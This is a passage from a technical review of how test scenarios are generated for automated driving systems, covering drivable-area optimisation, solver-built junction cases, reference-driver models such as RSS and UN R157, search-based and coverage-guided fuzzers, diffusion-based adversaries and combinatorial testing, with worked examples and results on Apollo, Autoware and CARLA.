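Althoff and Lutz tried the method on three cases. In the simplest, a car approaching an obstacle in its lane, the method raised the starting speed from 20 m/s to 44.8 m/s (161 km/h), which made a crash almost unavoidable. The second case was a two-lane street in Munich with a parked car in the ego vehicle's lane. The method raised the ego vehicle's speed from 14 to 17.9 m/s and moved the vehicles in the other lane closer together, leaving a single gap. If the ego vehicle moved into the gap, it had to swerve again immediately.

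The third case was a rural road where construction blocked the ego vehicle's lane for about 60 m, with a truck and then a car coming the other way. After the changes, the ego vehicle had to brake hard for the truck and then speed through the narrow stretch just before the car reached it. CCTest would treat the truck and the car as separate encounters, but here the way the ego vehicle handles the truck determines how much time it has before the car arrives.

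The calculations took between 0.4 and 35 seconds on a laptop processor. Althoff and Lutz do not guarantee that they find the hardest case, because each estimate holds only near the case it started from. They also vary only the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, not how the vehicles move afterwards. Their way of computing the area is closely related to Söntges and Althoff's, so a very small remaining area may not be enough for a real car.

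### Adding vehicles with a solver

Karimi and Duggirala (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, start from a test case that has a safe policy and add vehicles to it. They define one case as harder than another if its safe policies are a strict subset of the other's. Because both sets are infinite and cannot be compared directly, Karimi and Duggirala construct the new case so that the comparison is unnecessary.

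They leave the movements of the existing vehicles unchanged, so any policy that failed before still fails. They then look for movements for the new vehicles and two policies for the ego vehicle. One policy was safe in the old case but violates a new vehicle's right of way in the new one, which proves that the new case is harder. The other policy is safe in the new case, which proves that it is manageable.

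The search has three steps:

1. A simulator steers each car along the middle of its lane, which gives a path that the car can physically follow.
2. A logic solver works through the possible orders of events, such as entering the junction, leaving a lane or stopping at a sign. It keeps the orders in which one policy breaks a right-of-way rule and the other breaks no rule. Karimi and Duggirala wrote the rules, taken from the California Vehicle Code, as logical statements.
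3. A second solver looks for speeds that produce one of these orders within the limits on acceleration. If there are none, it tries the next order.

Karimi and Duggirala's main example is a left turn at a four-way stop. In the first test case, another vehicle crosses from the left. The second case adds an oncoming vehicle that drives straight on. If the ego vehicle turns as soon as the first vehicle has gone, it may cut across the oncoming one, but waiting for both is safe. The third case adds another vehicle from the left, in the other lane. CARLA's built-in driving system passed the first case and failed the other two. It also failed the cases the researchers generated at a T-junction and at a Y-junction without signs.

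These failures count against the driving system more clearly than a failure with almost no drivable area, because the tester can show a safe policy that respects right of way and the cars' steering and acceleration limits. Karimi and Duggirala had first tried generating such cases at random with Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes, and found none. *CriSGen*, by Nonnengart, Klusch and Müller, also generates critical scenarios from constraints, with a focus on pedestrian safety.

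A solver's failure to find anything proves much less, because the tester chooses the new vehicles' routes and every car keeps to the middle of its lane. Keeping to the middle means the method cannot find a policy that involves swerving. The method produces a harder case than the last one until the tester decides to stop, rather than searching for the hardest case.

Both policies are also chosen with hindsight. The solver chooses the ego vehicle's speeds and the other vehicles' movements together, so the safe policy may depend on something a driver could not have known, such as when an oncoming car would slow down. Althoff and Lutz's method has the same problem if it uses a single known trajectory for each surrounding vehicle. Using a set of possible movements instead avoids this but makes the drivable area smaller.

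### Comparing with a reference driver

A reference driver is a model of what a good driver would do in a test case. If the model avoids the crash and the driving system does not, the system fails. If the model crashes too, the tester treats the case as unavoidable. Djoudi, Coquelin and Regnier (2020), in *A simulation-based framework for functional testing of automated driving controllers*, use optimisation to build a model that assigns the right decision, if there is one, to each traffic scene without any knowledge of the controller they are testing. They then run the model and the controller on the same critical scenarios and compare their decisions.

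UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires them to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented, and its guidance on critical scenarios includes a numerical model of such a driver. When another vehicle cuts in, the modelled driver perceives a risk once that vehicle has moved sideways by more than 0.375 m, the distance vehicles normally wander within a lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

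A tester can use these figures to calculate which cut-ins are avoidable. Suppose a vehicle moves into the lane while travelling 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower than the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle closes the gap by 11.5 m in the 1.15 seconds before braking begins. It closes another 5.5 m while the braking builds up, then 3.9 m more before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap is at least 21 m when the risk becomes apparent.

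A driving system with the same brakes that began to brake after half a second would need only 14.5 m. If it crashed at a gap of 18 m, the crash would not count against it under the model, although the car could have avoided it. This may be acceptable for a regulator, since the model sets a minimum that every system must meet, but the model is a poor guide to what the car can do. When the regulation was amended in 2022 to allow lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, its guidance gained a second model, of a driver who anticipates danger and starts braking gently before it becomes acute.

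Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that researchers at Mobileye, a subsidiary of Intel that makes driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. It defines how much distance a car must keep and how it must respond when the distance becomes too small. For two cars in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

*d* = *vᵣρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*vᵣ* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v_f*²/(2*c*),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *vᵣ* is the speed of the rear car and *v_f* that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *c*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Other RSS rules deal with sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility.

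The formula does not fix the values of its parameters, and the required distance depends heavily on them. For two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of one second, *a* = 2 m/s² and *c* = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay 56.5 m behind if it brakes at 4 m/s², but only 36.3 m behind if it brakes at 6 m/s². A car that responded in 0.2 seconds without accelerating and braked as hard as the one in front would need just 4 m. The RSS distance is what a gently braking car needs to be safe whatever the car in front does. A test case that starts closer than that may still be easy to survive, so using the RSS distance as the limit of what is manageable would exclude many useful cases.

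Karimi and Duggirala also tested CARLA's built-in driving system with RSS added as a safeguard on its actions. At the four-way stop, this version passed the first two cases and failed the third, while the system without RSS had passed only the first. It also passed the case at the T-junction. At the Y-junction the software itself crashed, apparently because of a fault in the map or in the way RSS had been connected.

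### How good a reference has to be

Li and colleagues object that finding a safe policy for a test case can be as hard as designing a driving system. If the solver or reference controller is not good enough, it will fail on some manageable cases, and a tester who relies on it will leave out those cases, which may be the most likely to expose a fault. In 2024, Li and colleagues had raised a similar concern about models of human drivers, arguing that showing a driving system does better than people overall can hide cases where the system fails and a person would succeed. They also noted that the reference controllers they had looked at covered only an ego vehicle and a vehicle in front of it.

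The third case at the four-way stop supports them. Anyone using the system with RSS as the reference would have called that case unmanageable, but the solver had already found a safe policy for it. This is a single example, and the fault may lie in CARLA's system rather than in the RSS rules. Still, even with a respectable set of rules added, a working driving system was not a good enough reference for a junction with three other vehicles.

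The objection is too strong as a general claim. A solver handles one case at a time, knows in advance what every other vehicle will do, and can take minutes to compute an answer. A driving system has to handle whatever situation arises, using its sensors and a fraction of a second of computing time. Finding one safe policy under the solver's conditions is therefore much easier than building a driver. The hard part is showing that no safe policy exists. A failed search by a solver or a controller is weak evidence of this, but an empty drivable area is strong evidence, because the calculation errs toward overestimating the area.

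The objection also applies to CCTest, since its two options amount to a very simple reference driver. But CCTest gives a definite boundary for each starting speed, and anyone can check the calculation by hand. Neither Althoff and Lutz nor Karimi and Duggirala can say how close their cases come to the hardest manageable one.

The other methods cover a wider variety of scenarios. CCTest covers four manoeuvres with three vehicles. Drivable areas work on any road shape, with obstacles and vehicles in several lanes, and researchers in Munich have since combined them with road layouts from online maps and simulated traffic. Li and colleagues would argue that only the nearest vehicles matter, but at the four-way stop the third vehicle affected the system with RSS. A tester who includes only the nearest conflict would not find that failure.

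Testers can combine these methods because they err in opposite directions. A tester can discard every case with an empty drivable area, then accept as manageable those for which a solver, or a random tree of trajectories, finds a safe policy. Some cases will remain undecided, and a failure in one of them should not count against the driving system until someone finds a safe way through.

Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, build the limits of vehicle dynamics into their optimisation, because they found that many earlier methods could produce motions no vehicle can perform. They then search for scenarios with the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another vehicle or, if the two collide, the highest collision speed. Every scenario they generate is physically possible, but the ego vehicle may have had no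 safe alternative, because the score does not require one.

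## Searching for crashes and broken traffic rules

In search-based testing, the tester runs a test case, scores how close the driving system came to failing, changes the case and runs it again until the computer time runs out. The tester needs no formulas for braking and acceleration and no list of manoeuvres, but the search usually doesn't show whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the failure.

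Search has several advantages. The tool in *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) changes only the car's surroundings and reads only its motion, so it doesn't need the source code or any knowledge of how the driving system works. Because it tests all the components together, it can also catch errors that pass from one to the next. Its tests can include anything the simulator can produce, such as pedestrians, fog and half a dozen vehicles at once, whereas CCTest allows three vehicles. A successful search produces a specific crash that an engineer can replay.

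AV-Fuzzer, LawBreaker and DriveFuzz mainly keep test cases in which the car came closer to a crash, came closer to breaking a traffic rule, or drove badly. Their developers call all three fuzzers, but they differ from coverage-guided and novelty-driven fuzzers, which keep test cases in which the car did something new.

### A genetic search, step by step

A genetic algorithm works like selective breeding: it keeps the best candidates, mixes their features, changes a few at random and repeats. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, used one to look for crashes in Apollo. (They are a different group from the Li and Sifakis team behind CCTest.)

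The tester fixes the road, the starting positions and the number of surrounding vehicles. The search varies what those vehicles do. At each time step, a surrounding vehicle keeps its lane, changes lane, or speeds up or slows down towards a target speed between 0 and 41 m/s. Each manoeuvre is a "gene", and the full list of manoeuvres for all surrounding vehicles is a "chromosome". The first generation is random, except that no vehicle may be in danger at the start.

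Each test case then runs in the simulator with Apollo driving the ego vehicle. Four times a second, AV-Fuzzer calculates the safety potential

δ = *d*safe − *d*stop,

where *d*safe is the farthest the car could travel without hitting anything, and *d*stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. It does this both along and across the car's direction of travel. Suppose the car is doing 15 m/s and comfortable braking is 3 m/s², so that *d*stop is 37.5 m. With a stopped vehicle 50 m ahead, δ is 12.5 m. With the vehicle 35 m ahead, δ is −2.5 m, although Apollo's hardest programmed braking would still stop the car in 31.7 m. A negative value is therefore a warning and does not always mean a crash. The score for the whole run is the lowest δ at any moment.

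The search then uses roulette-wheel selection, which gives test cases with lower safety potential a higher chance of going through to the next generation. It deliberately leaves weaker cases some chance too, because they may contain a manoeuvre that becomes dangerous when combined with others.

With a probability of 0.4, the algorithm recombines two test cases by picking a surrounding vehicle from each and swapping them, along with everything they do. With a probability of 0.3, it also mutates a test case by replacing one manoeuvre with a random one. For example, if a vehicle overtakes Apollo and cuts in, a mutation that makes that vehicle faster widens the gap and raises δ, so the test case tends to be dropped, while a mutation that makes it slower narrows the gap, so the case tends to be kept.

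Guanpeng Li and colleagues added two refinements to the search. When it finds a near miss, it pauses, fills a new population with copies of that case and mutates them at double the usual rate for five generations. When the score no longer beats the average of the last five generations, the search generates 1,000 random test cases and restarts from those whose vehicle paths differ most from the cases it has already run. This step takes little compute because comparing paths needs no simulation.

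### What the search found in Apollo

Each run took 3.6 minutes on average, so 20 hours of searching, half on a freeway and half on an urban road, allowed only about 330 runs. AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes in that time. Random manoeuvres produced one, and a method based on reinforcement learning produced five. Another 180 hours brought AV-Fuzzer's total to 59, but all 59 were variants of five types found in the first 20 hours.

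In one type of failure, Apollo's perception mistook two side-by-side vehicles for a single vehicle in the next lane, and Apollo accelerated into the one in its own lane. The 2024 CCTest runs left out perception, so they could not have found this fault. In another type, a slow vehicle drifted into Apollo's lane at 4.56 m/s, but Apollo estimated its speed as zero and failed to predict the cut-in.

Guanpeng Li and colleagues reviewed the crashes and judged all of them avoidable. This seems harsh for one type, in which Apollo was following a vehicle that stopped abruptly when it ran into the back of a stationary one. Apollo began to brake 7.3 m away at 41 km/h and needed at least 8.75 m to stop. Even a car keeping the RSS distance could have crashed, because RSS does not account for a vehicle that stops by hitting something. Apollo could still have avoided the crash by keeping its full stopping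 distance, or by steering into a free lane if there was one.

These results describe Apollo 3.5, an old version, and matter today mainly for the method.

### Turning a traffic law into a score

A car can avoid every collision and still jump red lights. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) therefore expresses Chinese traffic laws as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The variables describe what a driver would notice, such as the car's speed, the colour of the light ahead or a vehicle with right of way, so the same formula works on any map.

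For example, a rule might require a car to stay below 80 km/h at all times. The score at each moment is the car's speed minus 80, and the run's score is the highest of these. A score of zero or more is a violation. A run that peaks at 72 km/h scores −8, one that peaks at 78 scores −2, and one that peaks at 85 scores +5. The first two runs are both legal, but the second is closer to breaking the rule, so the search builds on it.

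More complicated rules combine such scores. If a violation requires two conditions at once, the score is the smaller of their two scores, and if either condition is enough, it is the larger. Suppose a rule limits cars to 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 m. At each moment, the score is the smaller of 50 minus the visibility and the speed minus 30. At 27 km/h in 40 m of visibility, this is the smaller of 10 and −3, so −3. At 45 km/h in 60 m, it is the smaller of −10 and 15, so −10. If those are the only two moments, the run scores −3, the larger of the two. The calculation compares metres with kilometres per hour as plain numbers, so changing the units could change which run looks closer to a violation.

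Sun and colleagues also split each law into the separate ways of breaking it. At a yellow light, for example, a car already at the stop line may hesitate until the light is red, or a car with room to stop may rush through. The laws they could test in the simulator gave a list of 82 violations. For each violation, the search keeps the attempt that came closest, and it removes the violation from the list once a run commits it.

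Apollo 6.0, which used deep learning in its decisions, broke 14 of the 24 traffic laws tested. Apollo 5.0, which was entirely hand-programmed, broke 12. 173 test cases also involved an accident, 96 of them with Apollo 6.0.

The search contributed less to these results than the figures suggest. Sun and colleagues compared it with random generation, at 420 test cases per run, in three traffic situations and with both versions of Apollo. On average, the search produced about 23 of the 82 violations and random generation produced 20. The situations were a T-junction, an intersection and a road with slow vehicles to overtake, each with four or five surrounding vehicles. They were probably hard enough for random changes to cause violations.

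The formulas can also count a violation when the car had no lawful option. The Chinese law lets a car that has already crossed the stop line continue on yellow, but it doesn't specify what a car just short of the line should do, so Sun and colleagues had to choose a rule. Their formula requires a car within 3.5 m of the line on yellow to be almost at a standstill within three time steps. Apollo needs 17.3 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the light turns yellow when Apollo is 3 m from the line at that speed, it can't stop in time, and the formula counts driving on as a violation.

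### Bad driving as a score, and fewer simulator runs

DriveFuzz looks for collisions, broken traffic rules and cars that get stuck. If a run contains none of these, it scores reckless driving, such as accelerating too hard, and uses the score to guide the next tests towards worse driving. It changes the weather, the route, the other road users and invisible slippery patches on the road. Kim, Jeon and colleagues found 34 bugs, 33 of them new: 17 in Autoware, 13 in CARLA's built-in driving system and three in the simulator itself. Some of the other vehicles drive in a straight line and ignore all traffic, so those vehicles may be at fault when a run ends in a collision.

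Each test case takes minutes to simulate, and much of the later work aims to run fewer of them. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a neural network to direct the search. *SimADFuzz* (2024) trains a model to predict the probability that a test case will lead to a violation, and includes that probability in the score.

Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that such predictions can mislead because they rest on correlation. For example, fast runs might drift from the centre of the lane more often only because the type of road causes both the speed and the drift. Raising the speed on another road would then do little to cause drift. They build a model of what causes what, use it to estimate the effect of changing one input, and simulate only the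 promising cases. With Pylot, another driving system, this found more safety violations than established search methods did.

*VioHawk* (2024) argues that a score identifies a promising test case but doesn't indicate which change to make next. VioHawk marks parts of the map as hazardous at each moment, such as the whole intersection while the light is red, and then changes the test case to try to draw the car into those areas.

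### Adversaries that learn

Reinforcement learning can also train a surrounding vehicle to cause crashes. A program controls the vehicle, receives a reward when the ego vehicle crashes or comes close to crashing, and learns over many runs how to earn that reward. Guanpeng Li and colleagues thought this worked poorly against Apollo because such a program learns from situations that recur, and situations almost never recur in a detailed simulator.

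More recent methods start from a model of recorded traffic, which also discourages the adversary from simply ramming the car. *SaFeR* (2026) picks the more dangerous of the movements that are likely for a human driver according to such a model. In the first stage of its evaluation, the ego vehicle replays a recorded path without reacting, so a high collision rate means that the adversary gets in the way of that path. A driving system that could brake might have avoided all of those collisions.

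Other methods use diffusion models. During training, developers add noise to real examples, and the model learns to remove it step by step. It can then turn pure noise into new examples (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*). For traffic, the model generates a set of vehicle paths, and a guidance term can steer them towards a collision as the model refines them. The refinement takes many passes, which *RiskFlow* (2026) notes as a drawback. Song, Ye and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of generative AI in this kind of testing and list weak performance on underrepresented data among the common limitations. This is a problem for crash testing because recorded traffic contains few crashes.

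*End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) uses collision guidance to control a surrounding vehicle, and tests rule-based, imitation-trained and end-to-end driving systems in the resulting traffic. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), one model both drives the ego vehicle and generates aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking. The paper compares two planners, and the one that performed better in normal traffic had the larger drop in performance when an adversary was present.

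*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports the clearest numbers. It generates dangerous scenes against a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the planner under study, and then retrains the planner on them. The collision rates below come from closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
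|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Built from fixed rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial, aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial, aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on adversarial scenes that were not aimed at a particular planner helped SparseDrive considerably but did not help DiffusionDrive. Training each planner on scenes aimed at it roughly halved both collision rates. These results measure how useful the scenes are for training, not how well they test a finished system, but they suggest that scenes difficult for one planner may not be difficult for another.

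### Finding different crashes

A search rewarded only for danger tends to find the same crash repeatedly. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting the search from many different situations. Apollo's planning component sorts every situation into one of 14 types, such as following a lane or turning at traffic lights. Kim, Han and colleagues extracted 80 possible transitions between these types from Apollo 7.0's code. They combined the transitions they could reproduce in the simulator with 32 kinds of behaviour by surrounding vehicles, and ran a genetic search from each starting point. The score rises as the ego vehicle comes closer to a collision, to getting stuck or to missing its destination.

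The search ran 20,635 test cases and produced 520 hazardous behaviours, about one in every 40 runs. Manual analysis reduced these to 156 distinct cases and then to 15 root causes. Kim, Han and colleagues patched four of the causes, and the hazardous behaviours disappeared. Few studies show that a failure has a specific cause that a developer can fix. However, the tester has to read the planner's code, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of search.

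Javanmardi and colleagues design their search to find varied crashes. They describe each crash by two angles, the angle between the cars' headings and the direction of the other car from the ego vehicle. Crashes with similar angles form a "species", and the best member of each species passes to the next generation even if crashes in other species score higher. The search varies the speed of the other car and the times at which the two cars enter an intersection.

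They compared this with an older version that groups test cases by those three starting values. In the run they describe in detail, the older version returned six results covering only two kinds of crash, both from the side. The version based on angles returned four results, all different, including rear-end collisions that the older version did not find. Its results were also more varied on average over ten runs.

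However, the ego vehicle in these experiments follows a fixed path at a constant 5 m/s, so they don't test a driving system. Each search evaluates 500 candidates in each of 60 generations, about 30,000 in all. If each run took 3.6 minutes, as in AV-Fuzzer, a search would take about 75 days. Grouping crashes by their geometry should also work for real driving systems, but it may find less with far fewer runs.

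### Where a search can go wrong

A local optimum is a test case that is more dangerous than any slight variation of it, although more dangerous ones exist elsewhere. Random restarts help a search escape local optima, but they can't guarantee that nothing worse remains. AV-Fuzzer found five types of crash in 200 hours, which may be all there were to find on those two roads with those vehicles, or only those its search could reach. Guanpeng Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a search finds no crash, the driving system may be good or the search may have been too short.

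The score can also fail to guide the search. When Apollo waits at the yield sign, the arriving vehicle passes a few metres from it whatever its starting distance, so all of these runs score about the same. A search that starts with short distances, where Apollo waits, can therefore find the crash at 90 m only by chance. A search that starts with long distances, where Apollo goes first, can follow the score to the crash, because the gap between the cars should shrink as the arriving vehicle starts nearer.

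The scores can also lead to the false rejections that Li, Sifakis and colleagues warn about, because an unavoidable crash scores at least as high as one that a better driver would have prevented. To address this, AV-Fuzzer counts only crashes in which Apollo hit a vehicle ahead or failed to yield. This determines blame under its rules, but a car can be to blame under a simple rule for something it could not have avoided, as in the yellow-light example.

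The score also depends on how the tested system drives. If one system waits at the sign and another pulls out, the same test case gets a safe score with the first and a dangerous score with the second. A tester therefore can't use the score to measure how hard the test case is, or to compare two systems that went through separate searches. Updating a system's software can also change the score. Apollo's developers were releasing updates every week in 2020, and after each one the old crashes were still worth rerunning, but their scores were for an earlier version.

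## Fuzzing for coverage and combinatorial generation

A search guided by a danger score tends to miss failures that the score was not designed to detect. Kim, Han and colleagues found a failure in Apollo that a search rewarding near misses would find only by accident, because it has nothing to do with other traffic. Before planning a lane change, Apollo checks that the distance between the centres of the two lanes is no more than their average width plus a buffer of 0.3 m. For lanes 3.5 m wide, the limit is 3.8 m. On one road in the simulator the distance was 3.88 m, so Apollo planned no lane change, gave no warning and never reached its destination.

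Coverage-guided fuzzing and combinatorial testing aim for breadth instead. A fuzzer looks for anything the car has not done before, while combinatorial testing works through a list of road and traffic features that the tester wrote in advance.

### Keeping a test case because it produced something new

Coverage-guided fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. To test a program that opens image files, a fuzzer starts with a few valid files, the seeds. It changes some bytes in one of them at random, opens the result in the program and records which parts of the program's code ran. If the changed file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and later changes it further. Otherwise it discards the file. This lets the fuzzer reach code deep in the program without needing a description of that code.

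In driving, the fuzzer mutates a test case instead of a file. Suppose a mutation slows down the vehicle ahead, and the ego vehicle pulls out to overtake for the first time. Nothing comes close to crashing, so a search for near misses may drop the case, but a fuzzer keeps it because overtaking is new. A later mutation can then place an oncoming car where the ego vehicle overtakes. Random changes to the original case would rarely produce both the slow vehicle and the oncoming car at once.

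The tester has to decide what counts as a new scenario. The simplest choice is to count a scenario as new when the surrounding vehicles take different paths, as in AV-Fuzzer's restarts. But different traffic can produce the same encounter. DoppelTest, a tool that lets the tested driving system control every vehicle, generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found only four distinct cases among the 52, since the others differed only in vehicles irrelevant to the ego vehicle. A fuzzer can avoid such duplicates by comparing what the ego vehicle did, or which parts of its code ran.

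### Comparing what the car did

*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) compares runs by the ego vehicle's motion. The tool samples quantities such as speed and heading every tenth of a second and summarises each one-second stretch with eight statistics per quantity, including the average, extremes and variability. A clustering algorithm sorts the stretches into ten groups of similar motion. Each run becomes a string of group labels, one for every tenth of a second, where a label might stand for waiting or gentle acceleration.

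BehAVExplor computes the distance between two runs by counting the positions where their labels differ, adding the difference in length, and dividing the total by the length of the longer label string. If one run has 100 labels, another has 80, and they differ at 30 of the 80 positions they share, the distance is (30 + 20)/100 = 0.5. BehAVExplor treats a run as new if its distance from every stored run is more than 0.4.

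This measure can mistake a delay for a new behaviour. Suppose the ego vehicle waits at the yield sign for 4 seconds, accelerates for 3 seconds and cruises for 3 seconds. In another run it waits for 8 seconds, then accelerates and cruises for the same times as before. The labels differ at 60 of the 100 shared positions, and the second string is 40 labels longer, so the distance is 100/140, or about 0.71. Cheng and colleagues wanted duration to count because a car that crawls behind a slow vehicle for a minute behaves differently from one that drives the same road freely. They rejected a standard comparison that stretches time to line up two runs because it would have treated those two drives as identical.

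BehAVExplor also keeps a test case if it came closer than its parent to a collision, to touching a line the car must not cross, or to ending far from its destination. It puts cases that fail on a separate list and does not mutate them further. Each seed has an "energy" that rises when its mutated copies fail or come closer to failing, and drops slightly each time the tool picks it. The tool is more likely to pick seeds with high energy, and it makes only small changes to the speeds and positions of the surrounding vehicles in them. In seeds with low energy, it gives some of the surrounding vehicles new routes.

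### Fewer failures, but more kinds

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0 in four situations: going straight through an intersection without traffic lights, turning left there, following a lane on a four-lane road, and changing lanes on that road. They compared BehAVExplor with random mutation, AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA, a search tool that trains a model to predict which cases are dangerous. They also ran BehAVExplor with its novelty rule switched off. They ran each tool five times in each situation, for 12 hours each time, then sorted the failures by hand according to what the ego vehicle did and why it failed.

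The first two columns below are averages per run over the four situations, and the last is the number of kinds of failure found in all runs combined.

| Method | Failures per run | Kinds per run | Kinds in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 32 | 5.1 | 10 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 39 | 5.4 | 12 |
| SAMOTA | 23 | 3.5 | 8 |
| BehAVExplor without novelty | 70 | 4.5 | – |
| BehAVExplor | 63 | 7.2 | 16 |

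Switching off the novelty rule produced more failures but fewer kinds of failure, fewer even than random mutation produced. This is the best evidence that novelty contributes something that danger scores do not. The 16 kinds include every kind the other tools found. In one, Apollo overtook by driving in the oncoming lane although the next lane in its own direction was empty. In another, it drove into a slow vehicle that it had treated as stationary.

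The advantage was small in the simplest situation, changing lanes, where BehAVExplor found 5.6 kinds of failure per run and AV-Fuzzer found 5.2. In about 60% of BehAVExplor's failures, the car did not reach its destination in time. In some of these, Apollo stayed behind a slow vehicle instead of overtaking, which many passengers would not call a failure. The result also depends on the settings. In the first situation, BehAVExplor found 5 kinds of failure when it described the motion at single instants, 10 when it used one-second stretches, and 8 when it used 1.5-second stretches.

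### Covering the planner's code

A tester with access to the source code can measure novelty as ordinary fuzzers do. For SafePlanner, their search tool for Apollo's planning component, Kim, Han and colleagues added starting cases that reached new code. In the parts of the code they examined, the tests ran about 84% of the functions and took about 63% of the branches at decision points. These figures exclude code that no test could reach and code for situations outside the study's scope.

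The gaps in coverage can be as useful as the percentages. When Apollo turns right at traffic lights, it is meant to stop, creep forward and then drive through. The creeping stage never ran in any test, which counting crashes alone would not have revealed. The test car always exceeded the speed above which Apollo skips that stage, so no variation in traffic would have tested it.

Kim, Han and colleagues also compared SafePlanner with weaker versions, running each for nine hours. SafePlanner found ten distinct bugs. Purely random inputs found four, none after the third hour. Versions without the systematic starting cases, or without the genetic search, each found about seven, so both parts contributed.

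Running a line of code tests it for only one set of numbers, so code coverage can miss failures. Apollo may well run the same code when it crashes at 90 m as when it merges safely at 100 m. Coverage is also of little use for end-to-end systems, because a neural network carries out essentially the same operations whatever the camera sees. Comparing the car's motion still works for these systems.

### Every pair in 16 tests

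Combinatorial testing starts from a list of features. If a tester lists five features (the type of junction, the weather, the time of day, the kind of arriving vehicle and the ego vehicle's manoeuvre) and gives each four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. With ten features there would be over a million, and running them all at twenty seconds each would take about eight months.

If the tester only wants every pair of values to occur together at least once, 16 tests are enough for the five features. The tests form a grid with four rows and four columns. The junction type changes from row to row and the weather from column to column, so each test has a different pair of those two. Each of the other three features is arranged so that every value appears once in each row and column. These three arrangements can be chosen so that any two of them, laid over each other, also give each pair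 of values exactly once. The 16 tests then contain all 160 pairs, ten in each test. Fewer tests would not be enough, because two features with four values each have 16 pairs, and each test covers only one of them.

Colbourn, in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, distinguishes such balanced designs, in which every combination appears equally often, from covering arrays, in which every combination appears at least once. Dropping the balance reduces the number of tests when features have different numbers of values. Six features with 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 values have 3,360 combinations. A balanced design for pairs needs 1,680 tests, but a covering array needs only 56, the number of pairs for the two features with the most values.

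The same idea extends from pairs to any number *t* of features, called "*t*-way" coverage. In an example from LogiGear Magazine with ten features of two values each, 13 tests cover every triple, while testing all combinations would take 1,024.

The argument for stopping at a small *t* is that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40% of the failures in a web server, a pair of values caused another 30%, and almost 90% involved three values or fewer. The US standards agency NIST argues that if no failure involves more than *t* factors, testing every *t*-way combination is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. It considers four-way to six-way coverage very strong assurance for software. It is unclear how far this applies to driving, because a crash may depend on exact distances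 and speeds that are missing from the list of test values.

Combinatorial coverage also has uses beyond simulated traffic. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) mentions combinatorial methods for retesting a driving system after its software changes. In work listed by NIST, Gladisch and colleagues used combinatorial coverage to find which combinations of conditions are missing from image datasets and should be collected next.

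### From an ontology to test cases

Someone has to write the list of features, and for road traffic it can become long and complicated. An ontology organises the list by describing a field's concepts, their attributes and how they relate in a structured way. An ontology for traffic might contain the concept "pedestrian", with a speed, a direction and a starting position, and a rule that a scene has at most two pedestrians. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023) notes that cars can also use ontologies while driving, to assess the situation around them.

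Li, Tao and Wotawa (2020), in *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*, turn such a description into tests automatically:

1. Engineers describe the car's environment as an ontology.
2. A program converts it into variables, the values each can take, and constraints on which values may go together.
3. A combinatorial algorithm builds a set of abstract test cases that covers every pair or triple of values the constraints allow.
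4. Scripts turn these into exact test cases that a simulator can run.

The ontology describes only the surroundings, so the same tests can be used on any driving system, without access to its code. *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation* (Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues, 2024) also draws on the rules of the road.

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) measured what combinatorial testing finds in two prototypes of automatic emergency braking, which brakes for the driver when a collision is imminent. These prototypes are much simpler than a full driving system. The ontology came from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the body that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, and allowed up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. Covering all pairs of values took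 978 tests, and covering all triples took 21,418. At twenty seconds a test, the pairs would take about five and a half hours and the triples about five days.

For comparison, they ran a genetic search and random testing ten times each on both systems, with roughly as many tests per run as it took to cover the pairs. They counted five kinds of crash: hitting the vehicle ahead, and a front or a side collision with each of the two pedestrians. They classed a pedestrian collision as front or side by which side of the box around the pedestrian the car struck.

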